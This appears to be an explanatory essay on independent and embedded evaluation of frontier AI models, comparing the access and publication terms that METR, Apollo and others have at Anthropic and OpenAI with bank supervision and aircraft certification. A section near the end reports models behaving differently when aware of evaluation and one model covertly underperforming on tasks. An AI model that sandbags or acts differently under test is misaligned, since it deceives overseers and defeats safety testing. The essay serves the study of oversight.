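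The developer usually runs the main tests and always makes the final judgement. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4. Outsiders tested GPT-5 in areas such as deception, hacking and planning laboratory work. OpenAI says these tests supplement those under its own safety framework. This arrangement is more like delegated certification than a bank stress test, except that the FAA could take work back from Boeing and refuse the certificate.

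Outside testers also depend on the developer for access. METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies have given it access and free use of their models. Unlike the Gujarat auditors, METR therefore has no direct financial reason to please the companies it examines, but it does have a reason to stay on good terms with them, because it cannot study an unreleased model without the company's permission. METR did not need the developers' help to test the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which had been published for anyone to download.

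### Embedded evaluators and the bank comparison

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them with employee-like access. He cited a precedent in banking, where some government supervisors work alongside bank staff. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff had begun such work, and compared them to resident bank examiners.

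Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. An evaluator with deep access can examine the evidence and publish a conclusion. This could solve a problem in both the Dexia and 737 MAX cases, where depositors and passengers could not see what the companies knew.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) bases many of its proposals on independent auditing in other high-stakes industries. It proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators would then try to confirm or refute. But it warns that this may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

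In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison with bank supervisors, arguing that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. The rules for accountants would generally treat having lived with or dated the people one audits as a conflict of interest. Anthropic's own criteria for independence exclude evaluators who own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

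Gyges is clearly right about authority, because METR can publish its findings but can't make anyone act on them the way a bank supervisor can demand more capital. Legal authority doesn't guarantee results, though, as the Belgian supervisors found with Dexia. METR's record on independence is better than the objection suggests, since it has published findings that Anthropic cannot have welcomed, including its review of the February risk report.

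OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the terms for METR at Anthropic with those for two of the evaluators at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
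| Staff and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Employee-like, with internal tools and company equipment | Selected models and training versions, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected internal tests, and records of earlier training and tests |
| Company's power over the report | No veto, but can require narrow redactions | Can request redactions of confidential information, though not just because a finding is unfavourable | Can request redactions, and bars results on models used only inside OpenAI |
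| What the evaluator may disclose about limits | Whether its findings depended on redacted information | How redactions and refused statements affected its conclusions | Which access it requested, which OpenAI refused, and the effect on its conclusions |

Some details of METR's position at Anthropic come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

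METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which analyses models' internal workings, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, according to the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks much like contract work. He welcomes the programme as a whole but says it falls short of Altman's promise.

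Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious restriction because tests before public release tend to miss those models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has influence over the company, will receive the complete findings even if the public does not.

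Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved. It also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. At Boeing, the doubts about MCAS's single sensor came up in internal emails and conversations, so these restrictions could hide the kind of evidence that matters most.

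OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Its evaluators can ask to speak to more employees. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. That is reasonable if a report would reveal how to get around a safeguard, but it should not need to delay an unfavourable conclusion for long.

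### METR's first report from inside Anthropic

METR published its first major assessment from this work on 5 November. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, not whether a particular model was safe to release. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

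The assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. The FAA's expert panel on Boeing conducted over 250. METR had internal data that interviews like the panel's could not replace, but the difference gives some support to Gyges's complaint about staffing.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the published assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it was not allowed to discuss. Outsiders had more evidence to examine after the 2011 European bank stress test, because the banks' holdings of government debt were published.

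A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the missing material. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December to provide it. She accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off the company continues to assess. Letting a second independent team see the full report would reduce the problem without publishing any secrets.

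METR's access has already corrected one misleading impression. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version and called it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Anthropic's public statement was not false, but readers would hardly have guessed the figure was so close to two.

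Mowshowitz cites METR's estimate to dispute another part of the Mythos 5.2 decision. He thinks Anthropic should have treated the model as crossing a separate threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Without METR's work, outsiders would have had much less reason to question the company on this point.

### What makes AI models harder to test

Unlike a bank's loans, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) says that joint work by Apollo and OpenAI demonstrated that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects models' behaviour. OpenAI also reported in November 2026 that one of its models had covertly underperformed on some tasks.

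Concealment by a model is a worse problem than weak elicitation, because even testers with excellent tools and plenty of time may record a low score. Testers can compare the results with records of ordinary use, where a model is less likely to detect a test. Apollo plans to examine internal use, and METR will look at records from training. Neither method can rule out concealment, but a model would have to behave consistently in many more situations to avoid detection.

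An AI model's abilities can also grow after release without any change to the model, because users build new tools, find better instructions and share the methods that work. A bank can likewise become riskier after a stress test, and a network can become vulnerable overnight, but a 737 doesn't gain new abilities through use. A pass for an AI model should therefore expire when much better tools appear, as well as when the developer changes its safeguards. If people can download the model, though, the developer can't withdraw it after discovering a danger.

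Nor can anyone check these tests against a long record of failures, as insurers can with security certificates. Suppose that ten models pass and that each has a 10% chance of contributing to a catastrophe. The chance that none of them does is:

0.90^10 = 35%

Even if each model carried an intolerable 10% risk of catastrophe, ten could be released without one, so such a record would be weak evidence that the tests worked. Less severe misuse can provide some information. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. The case is evidence that people may try to misuse models this way, but it does not show how much a model could have helped them.

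Some failures would also leave no time for a rescue. Governments guaranteed Dexia's borrowing, regulators grounded the 737 MAX after the second crash, and banks can replace stolen cards, but nobody can recall a contagious disease. For a harm that large, even a small false-negative rate may be too high, and the test should be only one of several protections.

### Why imperfect tests are still worth running

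METR has said that testing before release "is not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself", but it still runs such tests. Even a test that misses some dangerous models can reduce harm if developers act on the ones it catches and do not take much more risk when a model passes.

Results below the threshold are also useful. The rise from 8.4 to 15 working days gives Anthropic and its critics a trend to debate, which the company's general impression of the model would not. Developers can also learn from tests which safeguards to improve. Anthropic took extra precautions with Mythos 5 despite a pass on CB-2, which was a better response to an uncertain result than doing nothing.

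Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, says in the EconoTimes article that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Repeatable tests let a second team check whether the first one missed something. This is particularly valuable for elicitation, because if a more skilled team gets a higher score from the same model, it has shown directly that the first result was a false negative.

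*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes keeping CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on whether a model removes particular obstacles to making a weapon. For example, a developer could commit to stronger safeguards as soon as any plan in the expert exercise scored 5 out of 10 for feasibility. The number would be somewhat arbitrary, and the developer would still choose it, but outsiders could see in advance which result would lead to action.
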